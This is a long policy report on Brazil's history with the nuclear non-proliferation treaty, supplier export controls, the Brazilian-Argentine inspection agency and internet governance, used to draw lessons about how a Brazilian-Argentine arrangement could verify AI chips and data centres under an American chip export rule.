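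The charge fits the cut-off date well but is less convincing about technology in general, because Article IV protects civilian research and the treaty does not forbid enriching uranium. Brazil later built an enrichment industry and kept it after joining the treaty. Suppliers' export guidelines, which the treaty did not prescribe in detail, imposed much of the real restriction on technology.

On 20 February 2026 Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, applied the phrase to AI in a speech in New Delhi. Brasil 247's *Mauro Vieira defende soberania digital e governança global da IA* reports that he opened with Araújo Castro's warning and said it had become even more relevant. He spoke three months before the Beijing summit, so he was not reacting to the US-China talks.

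Brazil's dislike of exclusive clubs has limits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Brazil calls for more democratic institutions, but if they do not change enough, it wants to be one of the power brokers itself. The older idea that nuclear weapons could help Brazil get there also survives on the political fringe. In August 2026, the presidential candidate Renan Santos said that a country wanting to sit at the table with the United States, India, Russia and China would have to discuss having atomic bombs.

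### Thirty years outside

Outside the NPT, Brazil had no duty to open all its nuclear sites to the IAEA, which left it freer to develop its own nuclear technology. The military government that ruled until 1985 wanted to master every stage of nuclear fuel production, and in 1975 it agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. The armed forces also ran a secret programme without international inspections.

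Carlo Patti, a historian of the Brazilian nuclear programme at the University of Padua, says Brazil did not build a bomb mainly because it faced no serious foreign threat. "Brazil does not have nuclear weapons because it does not need them", he says in Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026). If he is right, the treaty would have done little military harm to Brazil, and the argument over it was about status and technology.

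By the 1990s Brazil's reasons for staying out of the NPT had largely gone. Its 1988 constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint inspection agency and accepted IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995, the year its members made it permanent. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso's government could therefore join without giving up much more, while staying out still made foreign suppliers suspicious.

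Brazil's Congress approved accession to the treaty through Legislative Decree 65 of 2 July 1998 (Brazilian government, 2015), and Brazil acceded that September. The decree tied accession to the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective measures to end the arms race and eliminate their nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers still have these weapons, but Brazil has remained in the treaty.

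Brazil's decision to join the treaty does not settle whether its position in 1968 was wrong. It seems to have joined partly because it came to believe in the treaty and partly because staying out had become worse than joining. It has kept making its old complaint as a member. An article from Amorim's time as foreign minister, which the Brazilian government lists under his name, called the nuclear powers' progress on disarmament unsatisfactory and argued, "What does not exist cannot proliferate."

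### Whether the treaty served countries like Brazil

When the US Senate approved the treaty, Firmage (1969) recalled President John F. Kennedy's fear that the world might have 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build them, and many other countries lacked the money, the expertise or an enemy that would justify the effort. But governments are also more willing to forgo weapons when they can see that their neighbours are doing the same. In April 1968, Australian officials questioned American experts closely about how far the treaty would let them go towards a weapon, because they did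 not want to fall behind if India or Japan suddenly withdrew. Mutual promises with inspections had some value to a government with that worry, even if the great powers had drafted the treaty for their own reasons.

Brazil had the same interest in Argentina's restraint, and Rusk told Magalhães Pinto that Brazil should want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in the Americas. The two neighbours solved that problem largely by themselves, years before Brazil joined the NPT. The treaty still helped Brazil indirectly, since a world with 25 nuclear powers would probably have been more dangerous for everyone.

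The nuclear powers did much less under the treaty than they asked of others. Timerbaev cites a combined American and Soviet total of 60,000 to 80,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War, a peak that came well after both had promised to negotiate an early end to the arms race. Washington and Moscow have since made deep cuts, but all five recognised powers still have arsenals. The treaty can have been both unfair and useful, and Brazil's conduct since 1998 suggests that Brazil agrees.

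### How far the comparison with AI holds

The NPT is a popular model for AI rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts it, with the IAEA, among the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments and technical inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that makes the comparison, argues that researchers use it for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. This report uses it mainly to examine how two rivals write rules for other countries, so the differences between chips and bombs matter little.

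The NPT is a fairly close parallel for how AI security standards could favour the countries already ahead. Washington and Beijing could define a dangerous model as one more capable than those their own companies had already released, and require a licence for anyone who wanted to build or buy a better one. Their companies would keep their lead, while a Brazilian developer would need a licence to catch up that the leaders had never needed. A limit based on computing power or test results would be less final than the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states, because the two governments could raise it as technology improved.

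AI poses the same problem as peaceful nuclear explosions, because the ability to find a flaw in banking software can help a bank repair it or a thief exploit it. Officials faced this with Fable 5 in June 2026, when they had to decide which uses to block, much as Rusk had to decide about explosives that could be used on mountains or cities. Brazil lost almost nothing from a ban on peaceful explosions in 1968, but it could lose much more from a ban on capable AI models now because AI's civilian benefits are already very large.

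Inspecting AI would be much harder than inspecting nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any has been stolen, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, there may be thousands of copies that no inspector knows about. Many proposals for AI inspections concentrate on advanced chips because they are more like uranium in being physical, countable and difficult to make.

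When the treaty was signed in 1968, governments owned the nuclear weapons and could promise to limit their own arsenals. The leading AI models are built by private companies, which sell them to millions of customers and have shareholders who expect growth. The US and Chinese governments could keep a promise of restraint only by making those companies comply.

There is no agreed test for which countries have reached a given level of AI capability. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, and by 1967 everyone knew which five countries had set one off. An AI model's measured abilities depend on who tests it, with what tools and for how long. Whoever ran the test would have much influence over the result, and a country without laboratories able to repeat it would have to trust that result.

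Brazil's bargaining position might also be worse than it was in 1968. The NPT was meant to get non-nuclear states to give up the option of nuclear weapons, so it needed their signatures, and they won Article VI and the 25-year limit in return. The United States and China don't need Brazil's agreement to set rules on who may buy chips or use a model. Brazil would have more leverage if the two powers wanted something only other governments could provide, such as inspections of data centres on their territory or prompt reports of incidents there.

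## Nuclear and missile suppliers' controls

Brazil kept its legal freedom to develop nuclear technology by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it still had to buy reactors, fuel and machinery from countries that could attach conditions. From 1975 the main sellers coordinated those conditions in private. Brazil asked to join them but was not invited. It joined only in 1996, after opening its nuclear sites to inspectors from Argentina and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

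### Seven sellers in London

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment, but it did not cover technology itself and did nothing to discourage sales of plants that can make bomb material. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, set out to close these gaps. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union first met in London in April 1975.

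France nearly declined to join. It had not signed the treaty either, and its diplomats feared that other countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger won them over by promising that members would decide by consensus, meet confidentially and leave existing contracts alone.

In November 1975 the seven agreed on guidelines under which they would export items on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards and show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a few per cent for most power stations or about 90% for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. The guidelines were not binding under international law, so each government applied them through its own export rules.

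The text remained secret until February 1978, when the IAEA published it at the group's request. The State Department had been reluctant, partly because the guidelines did not require *full-scope safeguards*, meaning inspections of all a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the goods supplied. It agreed to publication in order to calm developing countries' suspicions of a "secret cartel". British officials also worried about the group's image. The Arms Control and Disarmament Department's *Pages 9-11 from FCO 66910* (1977), a briefing from that January, discussed associating leading developing countries with the group.

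*We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) describes how Brazil's military government sought a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, arguing that the group should include large producers of uranium and thorium. The Carter administration discussed admitting Brazil and South Africa in 1977, but neither country joined at the time.

### The West German deal

In August 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that it could not guarantee fuel for Brazil's future reactors because demand for enriched uranium exceeded its capacity. The contracts allowed this, but Brazilian officials concluded that the United States was an unreliable supplier. They were already negotiating with West Germany, and on 27 June 1975 the two governments signed an agreement for up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

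Brazil wanted centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, but it got the jet nozzle, which forces the gas around a tight curve. Nobody had yet used the jet nozzle on an industrial scale. Patti and Spektor attribute the change to American pressure, but by their own account Bonn had decided against exporting centrifuges as early as May 1974, three months before Washington learned of the negotiations. West Germany shared the technology with Britain and the Netherlands under an agreement that kept it secret, which may have been reason enough not to export it. Bonn did not tell the Brazilians at first, probably to avoid losing the reactor orders.

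The London guidelines did not formally apply to West Germany's deal with Brazil, since the sellers agreed on them five months later and had promised France that they would not be retroactive. But the sellers influenced the deal by talking to one another while it was still under negotiation, and West Germany assured the others that it would impose tight controls. The IAEA's board approved the resulting safeguards agreement in February 1976. It covered everything Brazil received from West Germany or derived from those imports, but not what Brazil built independently.

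A compromise seemed possible at the end of 1976. The outgoing Ford administration offered Brazil economic aid and a guaranteed supply of fuel if it gave up the sensitive technologies. Brazilian officials replied that they could not cancel the agreement but might accept a moratorium, and President Ernesto Geisel discussed the idea in secret. Then an incoming American official told reporters about the talks, and Jimmy Carter sent his vice president to Bonn to oppose the transfers without involving Brazil. Patti and Spektor report that Brazil broke off the talks in mid-February 1977. The episode suggests that Brazil would have traded away some technology if it could negotiate for itself, but found it humiliating to have two other governments settle the matter.

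The Soviet Union, like the United States, was pressing West Germany over its nuclear sale to Brazil. In March 1977 the Brazilian Embassy in Bonn sent home an account of a Der Spiegel article reporting that it was now the Soviet Union's turn to demand changes to the agreement (Brazilian Embassy, 1977).

West Germany stood by the agreement, but it delivered far less than Brazil had hoped. According to the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*, the jet nozzle proved technically and economically impractical. Brazil has finished only one of the eight reactors. Foreign pressure contributed to the delays, but so did Brazil's debt crisis in the 1980s and the cost of the plants, so the controls alone do not explain why the other seven were not finished.

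### Fuel for Angra 1

Brazil's first nuclear power station, Angra 1, was an American design and depended on American fuel. In March 1978 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978), made the conditions for such fuel much stricter by barring nuclear exports to any state without nuclear weapons unless it had IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The rule applied to licence applications filed more than 18 months after the law took effect, and to first shipments at least 24 months after. The president could waive the rule, but Congress could overrule the waiver.

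Shea (1978), in *Proposed Letter to State on Brazil Exports*, records that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Angra's first load of fuel on 9 March, so it escaped the act, which became law the next day. Two commissioners wanted Brazil to confirm more explicitly, before any further exports, that it would not use American material in nuclear explosives. The supply of replacement fuel, which a reactor needs every year or so, was therefore in doubt.

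Under the new law, the United States could no longer sell Brazil the fuel, but an earlier contract made the United States Brazil's exclusive supplier for five years and set a $20 million penalty for buying elsewhere. Multinational Monitor's *Brazil's Nuclear Plans Get a Boost from Bush* (1981) reports that Vice President George Bush waived the penalty in October 1981. By then Brazil had arranged to buy 20 tons of enriched uranium from a British, Dutch and West German consortium. The Wilson Center says Brazil bought the first replacement fuel from the German company KWU.

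The American law caused Brazil delays and trouble, but Angra got its fuel. *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, had warned that no nation could use fuel services to dictate to others now that several countries had enrichment plants. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* found that restrictions in place before the act had contributed to American manufacturers' loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. When one seller refused, Brazil turned to a competitor, but the few governments that had centrifuges all refused to sell them, so Brazil had to build its own.

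American fuel sales resumed only after Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards. In *Proposed License to Export Special Nuclear Material (XSNM02999) to Brazil*, Stoiber (1998) recommended a licence for up to 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and described it as the first export of such material to Brazil under the 1978 act. The licence for Angra's first load had come almost twenty years earlier.

### The parallel programme

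In November 1976, with Carter's election certain to bring more pressure, Brazilian officials considered speeding up their own enrichment projects. Geisel authorised a secret programme in 1978. It had no international safeguards because it used none of the facilities that the West German agreement covered. The armed forces worked on enrichment, a nuclear submarine and nuclear explosives, and bought material and know-how abroad where they could.

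According to the Carnegie Endowment, only the navy's project succeeded. The navy and a São Paulo research institute built a laboratory-scale centrifuge plant there. Its machines were Brazilian, so no foreign government could withhold them. President José Sarney announced in September 1987 that Brazil had mastered enrichment. The navy then built the first part of an industrial plant at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo. Both plants could in principle have enriched uranium to weapons grade, but the Carnegie Endowment says neither is believed to have done so.

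Historians still disagree about how close Brazil came to a weapons programme. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017) concludes that neither Brazil nor Argentina seriously pursued a bomb, but it also refers to early-stage weapons programmes that both had ended by 1995. Brazil's military had also prepared an underground test site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which President Fernando Collor closed in September 1990. Preparing the site at least kept the option of a bomb open, so foreign suspicions had some basis.

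### The satellite launcher

Brazil's rocket programme brought it into conflict with a second group of suppliers. In April 1987 the United States and its six main industrial allies announced the *Missile Technology Control Regime* (MTCR), another set of shared export guidelines without a treaty. Its strictest rules set a strong presumption that members will refuse to export complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, or the components for them. Any rocket powerful enough to put a useful satellite in orbit could be turned into such a missile, so the regime covered Brazil's planned launcher, the VLS, even though Brazil called it civilian.

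In 1989 the French launch company Arianespace offered Brazil technology from its Viking rocket engine as part of a bid to launch Brazilian satellites. Washington objected, and the transfer did not go ahead. Washington had reason to worry about where such technology might end up, because that same year a retired Brazilian general who had run the air force's aerospace centre took a team of engineers to Iraq to work on missiles.

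Brazil planned to launch the VLS rocket in 1989 but did not do so until November 1997. The regime probably accounts for part of the delay, because engineers had to develop or find substitutes for parts they had expected to buy. Budgets were also short, and the project was already late in 1987. The first two launches failed, and in August 2003 the third rocket caught fire on its pad, killing 21 people. Some Brazilians blame the embargo for the disaster, but investigators also found poor safety management and years of underfunding.

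Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in October 1995, after creating a civilian space agency and passing a law to control exports of sensitive goods. The other members let it keep its VLS satellite launcher, which was a real concession. But membership did not oblige anyone to sell Brazil technology, and the launcher never reached orbit.

### Inspectors from next door

Brazil began to regain respectability in nuclear matters by cooperating with Argentina, its rival. Both countries were outside the treaty, and each was building enrichment plants that the other could not inspect. Cooperation started under military rule with an agreement in 1980, though Dunlap dates the first serious diplomatic efforts earlier. In 1987 the Argentine president, Raúl Alfonsín, took Sarney to see a once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment before announcing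 it, and received him at Aramar in 1988.

In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each government reports how much nuclear material it has and where. ABACC then sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones to count and measure the material and check it against the reports. In December the two governments, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed a four-party agreement, which came into force in 1994. It lets the IAEA use ABACC's work but requires the IAEA to reach its own conclusions.

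Outsiders had several reasons to believe this. Argentine inspectors understood the technology and had a strong reason to report a Brazilian bomb project, since their own country would have been its most likely target. The IAEA could catch the two governments if they colluded. The agreement also covered all nuclear material, including the navy's, so Brazil was no longer asking anyone to trust a secret programme. Foreign suppliers would probably have given ABACC little weight without the IAEA's involvement.

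Inspectors also found a way to do their work without seeing commercial secrets. In early 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, which was still under construction. It hid its centrifuges behind panels and said it was protecting its own technology. Later that year the two sides agreed to let inspectors check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges without seeing the centrifuges themselves. The inspectors could then follow the uranium going in and out, which was what they needed to know.

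### The 2011 clause

Brazil joined the London group, by then called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in 1996. The group had stopped meeting in 1978, resumed after the Gulf War revealed Iraq's nuclear programme, and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992. It now has the largest membership of any multilateral export control regime, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and its guidelines have become the global standard. The group still decides by consensus, as France insisted in 1975, so joining gave Brazil the power to block changes.

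In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model *Additional Protocol*, a stricter inspection agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, often at short notice. It is designed to find activities a country has hidden, whereas ordinary safeguards mainly check the material it has declared. Brazil declines to sign one. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this mainly to reluctance to accept further obligations while the nuclear powers fail to disarm, a position Brazil made official in its 2008 defence strategy. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its submarine project.

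In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that already had working plants, and that they make the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear supply. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group gradually came to favor a list of criteria for sensitive sales over a flat ban, and a 2008 draft included the protocol among them. Brazil and Argentina both rejected the protocol, though da Silva Costa finds that their motives had diverged by then, with Brazil seeking technological autonomy and international status and Argentina seeking export markets.

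The Nuclear Suppliers Group settled its rules on enrichment and reprocessing transfers at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2011. Under paragraph 6 of the revised guidelines, a recipient of this technology should have an Additional Protocol in force. "Pending this", the recipient may instead apply appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" approved by the IAEA's board. In practice, only ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency, fitted that description, though the text does not name it or either country.

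Brazil treats the clause as recognition that ABACC is an alternative to the protocol. The words "pending this" suggest an interim measure, but the clause sets no deadline, so Brazil can rely on it indefinitely. The clause covers only sensitive technologies, which Brazil mostly makes for itself, and it does not give ABACC the protocol's wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The clause matters to Brazil mainly because the suppliers' own rules do not class Brazil as a country with inadequate inspections.

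This was possible because the group decides by consensus and because Brazil had worked with Argentina for twenty years through ABACC, building a record other members could examine. The veto let Brazil insist on a change to the text that ABACC alone might not have secured, while without ABACC's record the veto would have looked like obstruction. The great powers could get exceptions with less effort. In 2008 the group exempted India from full-scope safeguards at Washington's urging, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil could have blocked the exemption but let it pass.

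### Did the controls work?

The case that the controls failed rests largely on timing. Brazil negotiated over a moratorium until early 1977 and started an uninspected programme after the talks collapsed. A former adviser to Brazil's National Security Council, interviewed for the Wilson Center collection, said that foreign obstacles had led Geisel to authorise the programme. George Vest, the American official who helped set up the London group, had warned Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology by itself.

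Brazil's nuclear ambitions predated the controls. It had tried to buy centrifuges in the 1950s, and in 1967 its military leaders decided to keep open the option of a nuclear explosive. They might have run a secret programme alongside an open one even if West Germany had delivered everything. The controls slowed the secret programme. Nine years passed between Geisel's decision and Sarney's announcement, by which time Brazil had a civilian government.

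Brazil's eventual acceptance of the rules is weak evidence that the controls succeeded. The suppliers as a group demanded full-scope safeguards only in 1992, after Brazil and Argentina had agreed to them. The United States had demanded them since 1978 without persuading Brazil. West Germany's change of policy probably mattered more, because Brazil had turned to West Germany to get around the American rules. In August 1990 West Germany announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear contracts, and Collor closed the test site a month later. But he also wanted to bring the armed forces under civilian control and end the rivalry with Argentina, so the timing does not prove much about West Germany's influence.

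The suppliers' controls seem to have affected the pace and cost of Brazil's nuclear programme more than its aims. They delayed the programme, and Brazilian and Argentine politicians used that time to remove the main reason for secrecy. If Argentina had built a bomb in 1985, the same controls would probably have looked like a failure.

### What an AI version would have to verify

The American chip rule of November 2026 cites a risk that chips sent to Brazil will reach prohibited users, so Brazil could offer to accept inspections. A regional agency could keep a register of advanced chips by serial number and visit data centres without warning to count the chips. This is the part most like ABACC's work, and it would address the concern about smuggling.

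It would not reveal who was using the chips. The same server can train a model for a hospital in the morning and for a banned customer in the afternoon without any change to its chips. Inspectors would need usage records that the data centre could not secretly alter, and the power to find out who owned its customers. They could perhaps use the approach from Resende and measure how much computing each customer used without looking at the customer's data or the model's parameters. Engineers would still have to show that such measurements are hard to fake. The agency also could not promise that nobody had copied a model.

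A Brazilian-Argentine arrangement for inspecting AI chips would also need somebody with a reason to expose cheating. Argentina feared a Brazilian bomb, but it has little to fear from a Brazilian data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese company, and might be tempted to do the same. Inspectors from the two countries could end up protecting each other's business. The arrangement would therefore depend much more than ABACC does on an outside checker, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. American officials could do the job, but Brazil would then be letting its supplier inspect its data centres, and would want something definite in return, such as licences by a fixed deadline. Brazil and Argentina took fourteen years to get from their first nuclear agreement to four-party inspections in force, and chips in use at the start of a similar process would be obsolete by the end.

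## Internet addresses and the cybercrime convention

Brazil won its exception from the nuclear suppliers after joining their group, but it tried to change two sets of internet rules from outside. In 2016 the United States gave up its special role in the internet's central address directory, as Brazil had long demanded, though on American terms. Brazil also refused at first to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, because it had played no part in writing it. Brazil joined in 2022, although the treaty had not changed.

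### The address directory and the American contract

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the *domain name system* lets people use names instead. When someone in Lisbon opens a website whose address ends in .br, their computer has to find out which servers handle .br. That information comes from the *root zone file*, a list of every top-level domain (.com, .org, .br and so on) and its servers. If a top-level domain is missing from that file, people in practice can't reach its websites by name.

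The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, has coordinated this system since 1998. It processes changes to the root zone file, allocates blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries, and keeps registers of the technical codes that internet software relies on. Companies, engineers and civil groups help make its rules alongside governments, an arrangement called *multistakeholder governance*. Governments advise ICANN's board through a committee, but the board may reject that advice, and government officials cannot be voting members of the board.

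The internet grew out of a US Defense Department network, and the US government kept a contract with ICANN through the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). If Brazil's registry wanted to replace one of the servers for .br, it sent a request to ICANN. ICANN checked the request, NTIA authorised the change after confirming that ICANN had followed its procedures, and the American company Verisign edited the root zone file.

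In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016), Strickling, the head of NTIA, told the Senate that this role was "limited and clerical in nature" and involved no judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) also describes the work as clerical, but notes that the contract gave NTIA authority to refuse a change. NTIA had never used that authority. Still, Brazil needed an American official's approval to change the entry for .br and had no say over .us.

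### Brazil's demands at the UN summits

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed on general principles but not on who should govern the internet, so they asked the UN secretary-general to set up a working group to prepare for the Tunis meeting.

Melo (2005) reports in *Brazil supports international forum to discuss internet governance* that Brazil wanted an international forum on internet governance and in July 2005 offered its own Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, as a model. CGI.br dates from 1995 and sets strategy for the internet in Brazil, including the .br domain. Of its 21 members, eight represent the federal government, one represents the state governments' science and technology secretaries, and the rest come from business, civil society groups, universities and the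 technical community. Brazil's foreign ministry says in *Internet Governance* that the committee has inspired other countries, the EU and the OECD.

In September 2005 Brazil told a preparatory meeting that the forum should be a place of decision as well as dialogue, "otherwise it will be seen as nothing but a kindergarten". The same speech, *Brazil's Statement On Internet Governance to the WSIS Prepcom III*, called for global oversight of internet public policy. It endorsed three of the working group's four models, presumably leaving out the one with no new oversight body. The journalist Edla Lula (2005) reported in *At UN summit, Brazil will ask for change* that the Brazilian delegation argued that management tied to one country was a poor way to deal with cross-border problems such as crime.

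Brazil's practice at home was in some tension with its demands abroad. The federal government sat on CGI.br alongside companies and campaigners, yet it wanted governments to have more authority over ICANN, which companies and engineers largely ran. But it had more power in CGI.br, which operates under Brazilian law and gives it eight votes, than in ICANN, which operated under another country's law and where Brazil could only give advice.

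The United States did not want to share its role, and in mid-2005 it announced that it would continue to authorise changes to the root zone file. The compromise in Tunis created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to governments and everyone else. The IGF could discuss almost anything about the internet, but it had no oversight function and could not make binding decisions. Governments also agreed to work towards "enhanced cooperation" on public policy, a phrase vague enough for each side to interpret as it liked. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, two later working groups on enhanced cooperation produced only controversial reports.

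Besides the forum, Brazil gained an agreement among the governments in Tunis that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain. This addressed the worry about .br fairly directly, but it was a political commitment, and NTIA still approved the changes.

### NETmundial

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance. Journalists used them to reveal that the agency had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She responded by calling for a world conference on internet governance.

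The NSA leaks made it much harder for Washington to present itself as a neutral caretaker of the internet, even though ICANN had little to do with the spying. The NSA collected data from cables and companies, and could have continued no matter who approved changes to the root zone file. In October 2013 the organisations that coordinate the internet's technical systems, including ICANN, called for ICANN's functions to become global faster, with all governments taking part on an equal footing. That same week ICANN's chief executive met Rousseff in Brasília and agreed to support her conference.

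The conference, NETmundial, took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. CGI.br was one of the organisers. A committee prepared a draft from 188 contributions sent in from 46 countries, and the public made 1,370 comments on it. The organisers counted 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including people who joined remotely (NETmundial, 2014). About 800 took part in the negotiations in person, according to Internet Policy Review's *World internet cup in Brazil* (2014). Speakers queued at separate microphones for governments, companies, civil groups, and academics and engineers, and spoke in turn. Smaller groups then revised the text.

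The NETmundial meeting produced a list of principles and a plan for future work in two days, though its statement (NETmundial, 2014) is explicitly non-binding. The organisers declared "rough consensus", an engineers' term for general agreement despite some objections. Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”*, reports that Russia, Cuba, India and the civil society group did not agree to the final document. Civil society wanted stronger language on mass surveillance and on net neutrality, the principle that network companies should treat all traffic alike. The weak language on surveillance was awkward because American spying had prompted the conference.

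APC, an international network of civil society organisations, recorded complaints that the meeting lacked clear procedures, which left a lot of room to steer it. Even if a meeting is open to a wide range of people, whoever edits the draft can have most of the influence. Brazil wants more inclusive AI talks, but a seat in such a meeting would be worth less if Brazil did not know how the text would be settled.

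### Why Washington let go

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that the United States would end its oversight of ICANN. This was almost six weeks before NETmundial, so the meeting cannot have caused the decision. NTIA presented the decision as the last phase of a privatisation that the US government had outlined in 1997. A 1998 US policy statement had promised a transition to private leadership, which officials then expected to complete by 2000.

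But the old plan does not explain why Washington acted when it did. It had let the original deadline pass, said in 2005 that it would keep its role, and gone on renewing the contract. By 2014 it had new reasons to act. In effect, it gave up a clerical role partly to stop other governments from gaining real power over the internet. At a 2012 conference in Dubai of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, 89 countries had supported a resolution to expand the ITU's authority over internet issues. The United States was in the minority. Strickling told senators that some governments used NTIA's role to justify their demands for UN control. By 2016 almost 30 of the 89 had supported the American-approved plan in ICANN's advisory committee.

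Brazil probably added to this pressure, along with many other countries and the technical organisations. The NETmundial conference had been announced before NTIA made its decision public, so it may have affected the timing. But Strickling did not mention NETmundial in his testimony, and American officials had enough other reasons to act.

NETmundial's participants called for ICANN to become a truly international organisation whose accountability others could verify. When ICANN's community later worked on reforms, it adopted NETmundial's definition of accountability, which required independent checks and balances as well as review and redress. The plan for the handover came from a separate process, as RIPE NCC's *NETmundial Concludes with Multistakeholder Statement* noted at the time.

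NTIA set the most important condition before that process started, when it said it would not accept any plan that replaced it with an organisation led by governments. This ruled out Brazil's 2005 demand for intergovernmental oversight. Within that limit, outsiders could contribute a great deal. Over two years, participants held more than 600 meetings and calls and exchanged more than 33,000 messages. They gave ICANN's community the power to reject its budget and remove board members, neither of which the US government had been able to do.

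Critics in Congress feared that Russia, China or the UN would gain control of the internet, and tried to delay the plan. The contract nevertheless expired on 1 October 2016. A request to change the servers for .br now goes from ICANN to Verisign without going through NTIA. Verisign makes the change under an agreement with ICANN, according to the Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022).

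### The power that remained

ICANN is still a California corporation with its main office in Los Angeles, so it must obey American law, including economic sanctions. It may need a licence from the US Treasury to deal with a domain-name company in a sanctioned country. No other government's sanctions restrict it in the same way.

In October 2017 Brazil dissented from a report by ICANN's reform group on this problem. The group wanted ICANN to seek a general licence from the US Treasury for its domain-name services. In its *Dissenting Statement of Brazil on the Draft Report on Jurisdiction* (2017), the Brazilian government replied that a licence would deal only with known sanctions, while the US Congress could pass a new law at any time. It wanted ICANN to have partial immunity, so that American authorities could not interfere with its global work but American courts could still hear cases such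 as employment disputes. Brazil's model was the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association under Swiss law that is immune from most Swiss jurisdiction.

The Internet Governance Project, an American research group that took part in the talks, gave several reasons why the push to make ICANN immune from American courts failed. Brazil and its allies had no detailed proposal. Immunity would have required help from Congress, where opponents of the 2016 handover might have used it to restore American control. Brazil pointed to a fertiliser research centre that had apparently gained immunity by presidential decree in 1977, but a president would have faced the same opponents. The community's new powers over ICANN's board also depended on California law, and immunity might have made it harder for users to hold ICANN to its own rules.

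This last objection is strong. Brazil wanted ICANN to be accountable to the whole world, but someone had to enforce that accountability, and an American judge was the most readily available enforcer. Brazil instead proposed independent mechanisms, which the community would have had to build and people would have had to trust. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi that autumn, Brazil's representative called the report's recommendations useful but incomplete, and accepted that ICANN would stay in the United States. The others agreed to keep discussing immunity.

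In 2016, NTIA lost its formal power to block an entry and ICANN's users gained new powers, so a column in Brasil 247, *O clube fechado da inteligência artificial*, is too harsh in dismissing the change as ceremonial. But the column is right that the company at the centre of the system remained American. Washington's authority over Nvidia and Anthropic also rests on their being American companies, and it has used that authority far more aggressively.

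### The forum after twenty years

The Internet Governance Forum began with a temporary mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent, as Brazil had proposed. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, which reviews the results of the Geneva and Tunis summits, records the decision.

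The forum still cannot decide anything. Some governments wanted to add a governmental track that would negotiate recommendations, but supporters of the existing forum refused. The final text provides for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". By Brazil's standard of 2005, the forum is still a kindergarten, but it has lasted and now has more than 170 national, regional and youth offshoots. Its lack of power probably helped it survive, because no government had much to fear from making it permanent.

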